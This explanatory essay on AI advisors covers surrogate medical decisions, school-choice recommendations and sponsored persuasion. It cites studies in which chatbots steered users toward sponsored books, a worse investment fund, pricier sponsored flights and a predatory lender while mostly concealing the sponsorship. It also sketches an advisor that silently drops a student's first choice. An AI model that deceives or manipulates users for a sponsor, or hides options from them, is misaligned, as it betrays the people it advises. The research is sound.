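Sometimes the patient can't be asked. Suppose a stroke leaves Omar unconscious, and his wife has to decide whether he should have an operation that might save his life but leave him severely disabled. In many countries she should choose as he would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that others should act on it. It cites a systematic review that found surrogates like Omar's wife wrong about what the patient would have decided in around a third of cases. Surrogates may also find the responsibility very stressful.

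Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026). It would use large surveys to estimate what a patient would want, based on characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. Critics objected that this treats a patient like Omar as a typical member of his group. Even if the predictor guessed correctly more often than his wife, its guesses wouldn't be based on his own reasons.

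In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing to train a language model on material from the individual patient, such as earlier treatment decisions. Such a model might detect that Omar turned down a risky operation because of his wife's illness, which a survey of men his age wouldn't reveal. They argue that this would answer some of the concerns about autonomy, and that recent progress in AI makes it technically feasible. Their article makes the case for building such a system but doesn't show how accurate one would be.

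*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) rejects the personalised version as well and proposes another AI tool. The dilemma in its title is serious. If Omar never wrote anything relevant to living with a severe disability, a prediction from a model trained on his messages would be only a guess. If he wrote plainly that he wouldn't want to live that way, his wife can read it herself. But much of the evidence probably lies between those extremes, in remarks scattered across thousands of messages, too many for a family to search in an afternoon. A model could find those remarks and show them to his wife, which seems more useful than a prediction alone because she can judge whether he meant them.

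It would be better still if Omar had stated his wishes in advance, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), a review of the arguments, notes that most people never write an advance directive, and that existing ones often don't cover the situation that arises. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* questions whether prediction is a suitable use of digital tools at all. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends prediction by comparing it with the alternative, which is often an inaccurate guess by a distressed relative. That is the right comparison, but it needs testing. Researchers could ask people who can still speak for themselves what they would want, then check whether the model or their relatives predict their answers more accurately.

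Even that test would assume the stated answers are true. But answers can depend heavily on a form's default, as in Halpern and colleagues' experiment, so a predictor trained on such forms would partly learn how the hospital designed them. Messages and social media posts can also mislead, because people write them for an audience, and a healthy person's remark about disability may not reflect what they would want after living with it.

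Omar's doctors also need to know how bad each possible error would be. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that he would want the operation. If operating against his wishes would be three times as bad as withholding an operation he wanted, they should operate only if that chance is above 75%. If the two errors are equally bad, 70% is enough. His old messages are unlikely to show how he would weigh the two errors, but an advisor could have asked him while he was deciding about his knee.

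## Recommending when places are limited and others get advice too

By now the advisor has Mira's preferences and may also have a forecast of where she can get in. Most recommendations mix the two. "Put Middle first" could mean that Middle suits her best or that North will probably reject her, and she can't check either claim unless the advisor shows them separately.

Suppose the office uses deferred acceptance, and Mira's chances are still 0.3 at North, 0.6 at Middle and 1 at South. An advisor that thinks she is unlikely to get into North might drop it without telling her and show her a list with Middle first and South second. The list appears to show what she wants, but it omits her first choice because of the advisor's forecast. As before, she loses 12 points on average when North is left out, and she can't object because she doesn't know it was dropped. If North adds a class in May, the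 advisor may not reconsider either, since its list no longer shows that she wanted to go there.

An advisor can make the same mistake by ranking schools by their value to her multiplied by her chance of getting in. This gives Middle 48, South 30 and North 30. If the forecast for North slips to 25%, North falls to 25 and the list becomes Middle, South, North. South always has room for her, so the office will never reach North. That list is worth 60 to her, while her true order would still be worth 70.

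It is better to keep the two kinds of information in separate columns:

| School | How much you want it | Chance if you are considered | Place on your list |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | About 30% | First |
| Middle | 80 | About 60% | Second |
| South | 30 | Certain | Third |

Mira has the final say on the first column, and if she doubts the second, she can ask where its figures come from. New York City already shows applicants their chances separately. It labels each applicant's chance at a programme High, Medium or Low, where High means at least 99% and Low means under 1% (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*). The labels are accurate but coarse, since Mira's 30% and 60% chances would both be Medium.

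### Warning people that their list is risky

Even where a truthful list is safe, people need to know their chances to decide when to stop looking for schools. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2021) studied this in Chile, which uses deferred acceptance nationwide. In a survey of 48,929 applicants, only 17% said they knew a randomly chosen nearby school well. The most common reason for not listing more schools, given by 35%, was that they expected to get into one already on their list. Many were wrong, and applicants who had some risk of getting no place put their chance of getting one at 76% on average, when it was 44%.

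The Chilean platform estimated each applicant's risk of getting no place by simulating the match 500 times with the lists it had so far. It warned anyone whose risk was at least 30%. Arteaga and colleagues compared applicants just above that cutoff with nearly identical applicants just below it, who saw no warning. The warning led about 22% to add at least one school, and these applicants cut their risk by 15.5 percentage points, or 58%. The warning did not lead most applicants to add a school, so the average fall in risk across everyone just above the cutoff was only 3.3 points.

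The applicants who added schools also ended up at better ones by some measures. Their schools' value added, an estimate of how much a school raises test scores, was 0.10 standard deviations higher, roughly the effect of a much better teacher. These schools paid teachers 12% more but were also more likely to charge fees. The estimated gain in value added was large for better-off students and small, though uncertain, for poorer ones.

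Comparing people near a cutoff gives little evidence about those far from it, but a randomised trial provides some. Ten thousand applicants whose lists were still risky after earlier warnings got another warning on WhatsApp. By the deadline, it had led 4.4% of them to add a school. That is a much smaller share, as one would expect among people who had already ignored a warning, but the effect appeared at nearly all levels of risk.

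New Haven, Connecticut, emailed 740 applicants whose risk of getting no place was above 50%, with a link to a simulator for trying other lists. Near the cutoff, 13.8% added schools, which cut their risk by 42%. In both New Haven and Chile, messages that didn't mention this risk had little or no effect. Chile had tried telling people that longer lists improve their chances, or that successful families list five or more schools, and hardly anyone responded. A later Chilean message about the overall risk among applicants led people to add schools, but had about half the effect of a personal warning.

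### When a warning becomes steering

The Chilean warning seems mostly to have informed people. Applicants who saw it lowered their estimate of their chance at their first choice by about five points, but they said they would be just as satisfied with a place there. Hardly any dropped a school or put a new one at the top, and only about 1% reordered the schools they had already listed. Those who added schools nearly always put them at the bottom.

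Requiring longer lists worked less well. Chile made many applicants list at least two schools. Among applicants placed at their second school, those who had tried to list only one were 10 percentage points less likely to enrol than those who had added a second by choice. They had probably named a school they knew little about, and the places they didn't take up could have gone to applicants who wanted them.

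An exaggerated warning is the clearest case of steering. Sixth Tone's *Gaokao Results Trigger Wave of College Admissions Scams* describes Chinese consultants who frighten parents into signing contracts by overstating the risk of missing out on a university place. But an accurate warning can also mislead. If the advisor tells Mira only that North has a 70% chance of rejecting her, she may move it down her list, as many weak applicants did with the funded places in Israel. The advisor should add that ranking North first won't hurt her chances at Middle.

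A platform that warns applicants can also assume a wish they don't have. Suppose Mira lists North and Middle but not South. Her risk of getting no place is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%, just under Chile's cutoff, so the platform wouldn't warn her. If her odds were slightly worse, it would urge her to add a school. For most people that is good advice, since 89% of the Chilean applicants said they would be unhappy with no place, and 69% said they would be satisfied with the last school on their list. But Mira may be able to stay at her present school and prefer that to South. The advisor should tell her the risk, whatever it is, ask whether she would rather have South or no place, and accept her answer.

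*Designing Smart School Choice Recommendations* (Lepe, 2025) proposes recommending a guaranteed place to applicants who would otherwise have none. About 8% of Chilean applicants had no place after the main round in 2023. The system would use the schools each applicant listed to infer which nearby schools they might also like, then offer one with room. In simulations, this cut the number of applicants without a place by up to half and raised expected utility by 2–6%. A narrower version leaves everyone else's place unchanged, so it can't harm them.

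Lepe works for ConsiliumBots, whose developers also helped with the Chilean warnings. Nobody has tested the proposal on real families, and the simulations use utilities estimated from past lists, so they can't show whether families would be as pleased as the model predicts. Still, a real place at a named school is more useful than a warning, and the family can refuse it. The advisor only has to make clear that the school is its guess at what the family would like.

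### How readily people follow advice

About four in five applicants near the Chilean cutoff didn't respond to the warning by adding a school. Conversation with a chatbot may be more persuasive. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people in Britain. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

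The difference of 16 points is probably a better guide to the extra influence of personal advice than the 75.6%, because 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed advice. Nobody checked what people had done, so some of these answers may reflect politeness or poor memory.

People followed advice on health more often than advice on careers (73% against 65%). They didn't seem more careful when more was at stake. Even when another model rated the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it. Most of the problems were fairly ordinary, though, so these figures don't show how many people would have an operation because a chatbot suggested it.

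Giving the chatbot personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but the details came from a questionnaire, and an advisor that has talked with someone for months will know far more. In an exploratory analysis, people also followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them. The flattery may not be the cause, because the researchers didn't vary it.

Following the advice didn't make people better off than the control group. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed advice reported better wellbeing than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

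So an advisor can't take compliance or silence as proof that its recommendation was good. In the surveys described earlier, many patients had disagreed with a clinician's recommendation without saying so. If Omar accepts a recommendation for surgery at once, the advisor should still ask what would have made him choose exercise. It should show Mira the two columns before it suggests a list, so that she can disagree with the reasoning.

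### When everyone gets the same tip

When places are limited, high compliance can also make the advisor's forecast wrong. Suppose Middle has 60 places and draws lots among 100 applicants, so each has a 60% chance. A popular advisor then tells 50 more people, all of whom would otherwise go to South, that they have a 60% chance at Middle. If only one of them applies, the forecast is about right, but if all 50 do, everyone's chance falls to 60/150, or 40%.

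Mira's truthful list is now worth

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30) = 65,

down from 72. Middle still admits 60 pupils, so the advice has only changed which ones. That may be fairer if the newcomers had never heard of Middle, but it creates no new places.

Advice can do more good overall when it leads people to places that would have stayed empty. In Chile, 57% of the reduction in risk came from schools with spare places. Some of the rest probably came from places that other applicants would otherwise have gotten.

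Job seekers also compete with one another for the same jobs. What Works Growth reports, in a case study of one trial, that online job-search advice helped people get a few more interviews. The effect on finding a job was slightly negative, but the samples were small and it could easily have been due to chance. A trial like this can show whether advice helps the people who get it, but not what would happen if everyone got it.

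In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) used an online dashboard to show unemployed people information about vacancies and suggest suitable occupations, and varied the share of job seekers who received this advice from region to region. In regions where fewer than half received it, recipients worked and earned 8.5–9.5% more. Where more people received it, they harmed one another's chances by applying for similar vacancies, according to the study's abstract in a talk announcement by UniDistance (2023). A small pilot could therefore make an advisor look much better than it would be once most job seekers used it.

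### Limiting how often to recommend a school

An advisor can forecast how many people will apply, as well as each person's chances. To keep everyone's chance at Middle at 50% or better, it can send at most 20 more applicants there, which makes 120 applicants for 60 places. If it expects two in five people to follow its advice, it can recommend Middle to 50. But if all 50 follow it, the chance drops to 40% again, so a careful advisor would plan for more people to follow its advice than it expects.

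Chiang and colleagues built such a system for New York's high schools. It was meant for students from middle schools that rarely send anyone to high-performing high schools, and would tell them about nearby programmes where their chances were High. First they simulated recommending every suitable programme to every such student. If a fifth of the students ranked one of these programmes first, only 70% of those considered for it got in, although each originally had at least a 99% chance. Students with just one suitable programme nearby fared worst, at about 52%.

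Their method searches for the largest number of recommendations each programme can receive while acceptance stays above a target. It then distributes them so that as many students as possible get one before anyone gets a second. In the simulation, this cut recommendations from 26,325 to 16,175 but raised the number of students who got a recommended programme from 1,597 to 1,744.

The city tried it by email in autumn 2025. Among the 444 students who received recommendations, 16.4% listed at least one recommended programme. In a control group of 822, 10.5% listed a programme that the system would have recommended to them. In the first group, 5.6% got a place at such a programme, compared with 3.3% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. No student was rejected by a recommended programme, but only 25 got far enough down their lists to be considered by one. A trial this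 small could hardly have caused crowding in a city with more than 70,000 applicants, so it shows that people respond to such emails but not whether the limits work.

Last year's data may also be a poor guide to this year. The simulator reproduced 98.2% of the results for the year it was built on, but 88.6% for the next year. When Chiang and colleagues recalculated the limits with the newer applications, four of the 15 programmes in the trial could no longer take any recommended students without missing the target. An advisor should therefore give Mira a range instead of a single figure.

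Limiting how often an advisor can recommend a programme creates a conflict of loyalty if the advisor works for Mira. If it has used up its recommendations for Middle by the time she asks, and keeps quiet about Middle to protect other applicants, it has steered her, however good its reasons. The New York emails avoided this because students could look up every programme and their chances elsewhere, so the emails only drew attention to some programmes. An advisor that may be Mira's only source of information should tell her about Middle anyway and lower the forecast: "Last year, 60% of people like you got in. Many others are getting the same suggestion, so we expect 40–60% this year."

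Asking people what they want should also reduce crowding, because they want different things. The New York system considered schools' performance, distance and chances of admission, but not students' interests. In a survey afterwards, the most common reason families gave for ignoring a recommendation was that the programme's subject didn't suit their child. If the system had asked about interests, it could have recommended different schools to students who liked music and students who liked engineering. Chiang and colleagues also mention that Behaghel and colleagues took crowding into account when recommending jobs in their work with the French public employment service.

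### China's 2026 application season

China has probably run the largest experiment in giving many people similar advice, though nobody designed it as one. About 12.9 million people registered for the gaokao, the national college entrance exam, in 2026, and then had to choose among thousands of university programmes. Around 10 June, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance released free application tools. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (2026) describes the tools as part of a contest to win users for the companies' AI models. The education ministry relaunched its own free service on 13 June, with past admissions data for universities across 31 provincial-level regions.

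Zhang reports that 78.4% of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draft an application plan, and that over 60% of parents considered AI's recommendations a key reference. The same market research firm's forecast of 92 million users should be treated with more caution. It amounts to about seven users per candidate, so it must include many relatives or count people once for each tool. Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) cites media reports that more than 10 million people used Baidu's assistant in one day in June 2025.

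For many families, the alternative to AI advice is no advice at all, since private consultants can charge tens of thousands of yuan. *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) describes a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who couldn't afford a consultant and asked several chatbots instead. His family had known only about universities near home. The chatbots showed him places across the country that might admit his son with his score, perhaps even in Shenzhen, where the son dreams of studying. This was a real gain for the family, and the wish to study in Shenzhen came from the son rather than from a forecast.

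Other users worry about errors. A teacher told Xinhua that the tools may miss the latest guidance or misunderstand the application rules, and an industry observer quoted by Zhang said they sometimes invent degree programmes. These mistakes matter more here than in a casual search because a candidate who relies on an outdated rule may not find out until the places are gone. Education experts also warned that overreliance on AI could contribute to a surge in similar applications, according to CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026).

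The admission rule determines who would suffer from such a surge. The applicants' guide *2026高考咨询Q&A丨考生最关心的100个问题集锦·概念解析篇(上)* (陈, 2026) explains that the system goes through candidates from the highest score down. It sends each one's file to the first university on their list that still has room and whose conditions they meet. Extra applicants with lower scores therefore can't take a place from someone above them, and the people at risk are those near last year's cutoff.

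Suppose a programme admitted students down to rank 20,000 last year, with 60 of its places going to students ranked between 19,000 and 20,000. This year, several tools recommend it to everyone in that range, and 120 of them, evenly spread, put it first. If the same 60 places are open to them, the 60 with the better ranks get in, and the cutoff moves to about 19,500. A student ranked 19,800, who would have got in last year, is now rejected. If that student listed only programmes with similar cutoffs, and the tools recommended those to everyone too, several of them may reject the student.

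This danger is plausible, but there seems to be no published measurement yet of how the 2026 tools changed real applications. *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload* (2026) examines a closely related subject, how online information affects applicants' choices, by having simulated applicants rank eight real programmes without knowing this year's cutoffs. Its results are not evidence about the admission system itself. Provincial exam offices have the data to check whether candidates with similar scores now submit more similar lists than before the tools appeared, and whether cutoffs have moved most at the programmes the tools recommend most often.

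## Keeping paid interests out of the advice

An advisor can understand someone's wishes and forecast their chances well, but still give bad advice because somebody else pays it to. This problem is much older than chatbots, and some of the best evidence comes from obstetrics, where the doctor who recommends an operation often earns more by performing it.

### Doctors and caesareans

American obstetricians who charge for each procedure typically earn a few hundred dollars more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth. When birth rates fell in the 1970s, so did their incomes. According to *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016), Gruber and Owings found in 1996 that a 5% fall in income led obstetricians to raise the caesarean rate by one percentage point. A falling birth rate doesn't itself make deliveries harder, so the lost income is a plausible cause. But this design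 shows only how doctors react to a change in income, not how many caesareans they perform for money in an ordinary year. More mothers may also have asked for the operation in that period.

Estimates of the effect of fees vary widely. A 1999 study by Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin found that the caesarean rate rose 0.7 percentage points for every extra $100 in fees. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery* reanalysed the same data, attributed much of the relation to coincidental trends, and estimated a rise of about one point per $1,000 in current dollars, which is far smaller even after allowing for inflation.

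Johnson and Rehavi studied mothers who were doctors, since an obstetrician can't easily talk them into an operation they don't need. In California, their caesarean rate was 2.1 percentage points below the 29% rate of other mothers from educated families. The whole gap arose after labour had begun, when the guidelines are often vague and nobody has time for a second opinion. Most of the gap remained when comparing mothers in the same hospital.

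They then compared ordinary hospitals with hospitals owned by an insurer, where nearly all the doctors earn a salary and a caesarean costs the owner money. Among mothers who weren't doctors, the caesarean rate was almost five percentage points lower in the insurer's hospitals. Among mothers who were doctors, it was about the same in both. A general dislike of surgery among doctors could explain why they had fewer caesareans than other mothers in ordinary hospitals, but not why that gap disappears where there is no financial incentive to operate. Doctors may still have chosen between the two kinds of hospital for reasons that the data don't show, and only 520 of them gave birth in the insurer's hospitals.

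### Agents who recruit students

Universities pay agents to find international students. Eastern Eye's *Universities invest heavily in agent fees to attract international students* gives estimates of £2,000 to £8,000 per student for British universities, and reports that the University of Greenwich paid over £28.7 million in 2022/23. If Middle paid £8,000 and North £2,000, an agent would have a financial reason to send Mira to Middle.

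Whether agents act on such reasons is much less certain. Times Higher Education's *Agents 'push students to universities that pay the most'* (2021) reports a survey in which 31% of 105 university staff thought that agents push students toward the universities that pay the highest commission, and 24% of 329 students thought their own agent was biased. These are opinions, and the researchers said that evidence either way is very hard to get. For example, the counsellor who talks to the student often doesn't know what commission the agency's owner has negotiated.

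The Australian Government's *Improving Integrity in the International Education Sector* (2026) cites media reports of education agents' commissions as high as half a year's tuition. It also reports that students who switched providers after arriving made up about 9% of international enrolments in 2024, but the data can't show which of them switched because an agent wanted a second commission. A better study would check whether agents' recommendations change when one university raises its commission rate. Such a study may soon be possible in Australia, where providers must now record the commissions they pay, according to *Education agents and commissions*, guidance from TEQSA, the country's higher-education regulator.

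### A chatbot that promotes books

With chatbots, researchers can assign the paid interest at random. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American eBook readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading models.

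| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

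The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of people who used the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books until the chatbot had instructions to persuade. All five models were then about equally effective. They mostly wrote more about sponsored books, by an average of 67 words, and added caveats to the others. They rarely made things up. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model criticized the alternatives, but the models picked their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that the criticism caused the choice.

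It is harder to say whether anyone lost out. The sponsored books were picked at random, so they were no worse on average. Participants could trade their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of them took the money. The persuaded readers may have found books they liked, or people may tend to stand by whatever they have chosen, as the patients did with the ticked boxes on their advance directives.

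### Why a dominated choice gives a clean measure

A dominated choice is one that is worse than an available alternative whatever the person's tastes. If an advisor talks someone into such a choice, the person's tastes can't justify the advice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes an experiment built around a dominated choice.

Participants first decided how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods, then picked one of two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. The first fund took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value, while the second took 6 units and 3%. Before market returns, someone investing 100 units a period would keep (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 units of each payment with the first fund and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 with the second. Market returns multiply both figures by the same amount, so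 the second fund is always better for this investor, however they feel about risk. The first fund is always better for anyone who invests less than about 67 units a period.

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the right fund. A chatbot instructed to promote the better fund raised that by 23.6 percentage points, to about 87%. When it was instructed to promote the worse one, correct choices fell by 29.3 points, to about 34%. The model, GPT-5 mini, could identify the better fund 99% of the time when simply asked to, so in the second case it was promoting a fund it could have identified as worse. If a sponsor's fund were equally likely to be the better or the worse one, investors would do slightly worse with this chatbot than with no advice. They would gain only if the sponsor had the better fund more than about 55% of the time.

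Human advisors on commission also swayed people toward the fund they promoted, but less than the chatbot did. With lay advisors, 80.1% of people chose correctly when the advisor promoted the better fund and 48.8% when the advisor promoted the worse one. The results for a small group of financial professionals were closer to the chatbot's, at 82.2% and 38.4%.

Competence protected investors less than it protected the physician-mothers. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many of them may only have been looking for the lower management fee, which happened to lead them to the right fund. A rule of thumb like that is hard to defend against a fluent argument. A doctor in labour is better placed to resist one because she knows why she doesn't need an operation.

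### How far this carries over to schools and treatments

The percentages from the book shop shouldn't be taken as forecasts for schools, because neither experiment closely resembles the choices Mira and Omar need help with. The books were cheap and a matter of taste. The choice between funds had a right answer, but the wrong one cost someone who invested everything only about 2%. Mira's choice matters far more, and no school is best for everyone, so if she picks Middle after talking to a chatbot that Middle pays, her choice alone doesn't show that anything went wrong. She also has weeks to think, and parents and teachers to ask. I expect this to weaken the effect, though people in the British experiment followed high-stakes advice readily enough.

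However, some choices in schooling and medicine have a dominated option. Under deferred acceptance with no limit on how many schools she lists, Mira can never gain by ranking Middle above North. The Israeli applicants who ranked an unfunded place above a funded one in the same programme made a similar error, and Omar would make one too if he paid more for the same operation by the same surgeon. An auditor can use such cases to look for paid influence without knowing anyone's tastes.

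### What models do when a sponsor is only suggested

A chatbot may favor a sponsor even if its operator hasn't told it to persuade anyone. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to prioritize certain airlines but left the decision to them. The models chose between two equivalent flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to well-off users 64% of the time and to poorer users 49%.

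Models that recommended the sponsor less often didn't necessarily disclose the sponsorship. In one test, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to mention it 98% of the time and GPT-5.1 89% of the time. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender 71% of the time. Newer models have replaced these, but the differences between their results suggest that developers have to test their own models rather than rely on results for another.

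*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) studied the same conflict more abstractly, using Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. Each of eight AI models had the true number and the goal of getting the other party to act on a slightly larger one. The models reported almost exactly the true number plus their bias, the gap between the two numbers, whereas the theory allows them to convey only which of a few broad ranges the true number falls in.

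Suppose a clinic's chatbot is biased towards selling each patient 2.4 more physiotherapy sessions than they need. By this pattern, it would tell a patient who needs six sessions to buy 8.4. Anyone who knew the size of the bias could subtract it, but most patients wouldn't know there was one. Asking the models to be honest, or to maximise their own payoff, made almost no difference. Some reasoning models could follow the theoretical strategy nearly every time when told how many groups the theory allows, so they could have been vaguer and more strategic than they were. A sales conversation leaves more room for selective emphasis than this game with numbers, but an auditor can easily find a constant exaggeration.

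### Why some disclosures work and others don't

The usual remedy is to tell people about the conflict of interest. In the book shop, sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5% when people saw labels and a warning. That drop could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a drop of about 12 points. In the fund experiment, some investors learned that a bank had supplied the chatbot and would earn a bonus depending on their choice. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of these investors chose correctly, compared with 34.4% of those who didn't know about the bank. But they didn't know which fund paid the bonus, so even a suspicious investor couldn't tell which fund the chatbot might be biased toward.

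Other warnings have done no better. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a study in which people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that took their side. A label warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users more than the facts support, changed how people saw it but not its influence on them. People can also miss a disclosure. In an experiment with 179 people, Tang, Sun and colleagues (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024) put ads into a chatbot's answers. Of those who had a disclosure on screen, 49% noticed no ads.

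In one experiment, disclosure made a chatbot less persuasive when it included the chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no disclosure and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The label gave people little new information, since at least 98% of each group knew they were talking to an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim.

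Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisors who had seen the jar up close. Some advisors earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisors had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning or expected people to discount what they said. People did discount the advice, but not enough, and their guesses were further off than when the conflict stayed hidden.

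I think three differences may reconcile these results. The first is how much the disclosure explained. The bank's investors didn't know which fund it favoured. The book buyers knew which books the shop was promoting, but not that the chatbot would play down the rest. Only Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group learned both the aim and the method.

The studies also differed in whether the advisor could respond to the disclosure. Cain and colleagues' advisors knew about it and adjusted their advice, and some of the book-selling models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr never told their chatbot what people had seen. Finally, most people already have some opinion about a public policy to rely on, but someone comparing unfamiliar books or funds may have little besides the advice.

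Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, or shown people a chatbot's instructions before they chose a school or treatment. If showing people the instructions in the book shop had halved the extra effect of persuasion, about 44% would still have picked a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot described all books neutrally.

### Advertising in chatbots today

Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI has started to put advertisements in ChatGPT. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), Google uses both the question and the generated answer to choose ads for its AI Overviews, and Microsoft uses signals from the conversation. This doesn't mean that advertisers pay for the recommendations themselves. But an advertiser would learn a lot from a conversation about Omar's knee, and *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) warns that advertisers who bid on individual questions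 might gain access to sensitive ones. That paper designs a way to place marked ads inside answers, and its measure of "social welfare" counts the benefit to advertisers and the platform but not to users.

Institutions can also try to influence a chatbot without paying its developer. Employers already publish material with chatbots in mind, as described earlier, and a university or clinic could do the same. Some ads now target the software instead of the person. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that deliver ads to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, and cites research on attacks that manipulate which tools an agent prefers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) says that website owners want assistants to show their ads, but assistants' makers have little reason to show ads that earn them nothing. It suggests sharing the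 ad revenue with the makers or forcing assistants to carry the ads. Sharing the revenue would give the makers a stake in what users buy.

A developer also has its own interests. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) finds that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them.

### What EU law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's decisions, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similar way. The Act's preamble says that lawful advertising isn't in itself manipulation of this kind. A chatbot that talked patients into needless surgery might well break Article 5, but one that cost investors 2% of their savings probably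 wouldn't.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. A label giving much the same information made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They point to the EU's separate regulation on political advertising as a better model, since it requires ads to name their sponsor and, if they are targeted using personal data, to explain how their audience was selected. Neither of the two AI Act articles addresses advice that a sponsor has distorted but that does no provable, significant harm.

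The U.S. Federal Trade Commission already treats a ranking that looks objective as potentially deceptive if it depends on undisclosed payments. Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors, which would cover many people Mira's age.

### Weighing the remedies

A ban on payments removes the motive to steer, and it works even if users don't notice the steering. Australia considered teaching students about commissions, judged this highly unlikely to change the behaviour of dishonest agents, and banned commissions for students who switch providers after arriving. But agents can still earn commission on a student's first enrolment, according to Study Australia's *New rules on agent commissions for onshore student transfers*. Students make that first choice from abroad, when they know least about the providers.

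A ban can also leave the opposite incentive in place. In the insurer's hospitals in California, other mothers had fewer caesareans but more serious tears and haemorrhages, so paying doctors a salary didn't simply remove a bias. Losing advertising income would also bring back fees that some people can't afford.

A fiduciary duty would oblige developers to put the user's interests before their own. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a conflict of interest breaches this duty even if it does no harm. That standard would help in cases like the book shop, where nobody could easily prove a loss. Users can't detect a breach from a conversation in which every answer seems helpful, so the paper also calls for independent review of how developers train and evaluate their models. Such a duty isn't enough by itself, since doctors already owe one to their patients and caesarean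 rates still varied with financial incentives.

Another option is to separate the system that recommends from the one that sells. Salvi and colleagues propose this but haven't tested it directly. Their results are encouraging, because a chatbot that only put sponsored books at the top of its list raised sponsored choices by about 7 points above chance, compared with 41 points for one that argued for them. The recommending model shouldn't know who the sponsors are, and the advertising system shouldn't see what Omar says about his health. Separating the systems still wouldn't stop material that institutions have planted on the web from reaching the model through its sources.

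Publishing the chatbot's instructions is easy and may halve the chatbot's influence if people read them. But the instructions don't reveal a preference that the developer has trained into the model, and a dishonest operator could publish false ones, so an auditor would need to be able to check them.

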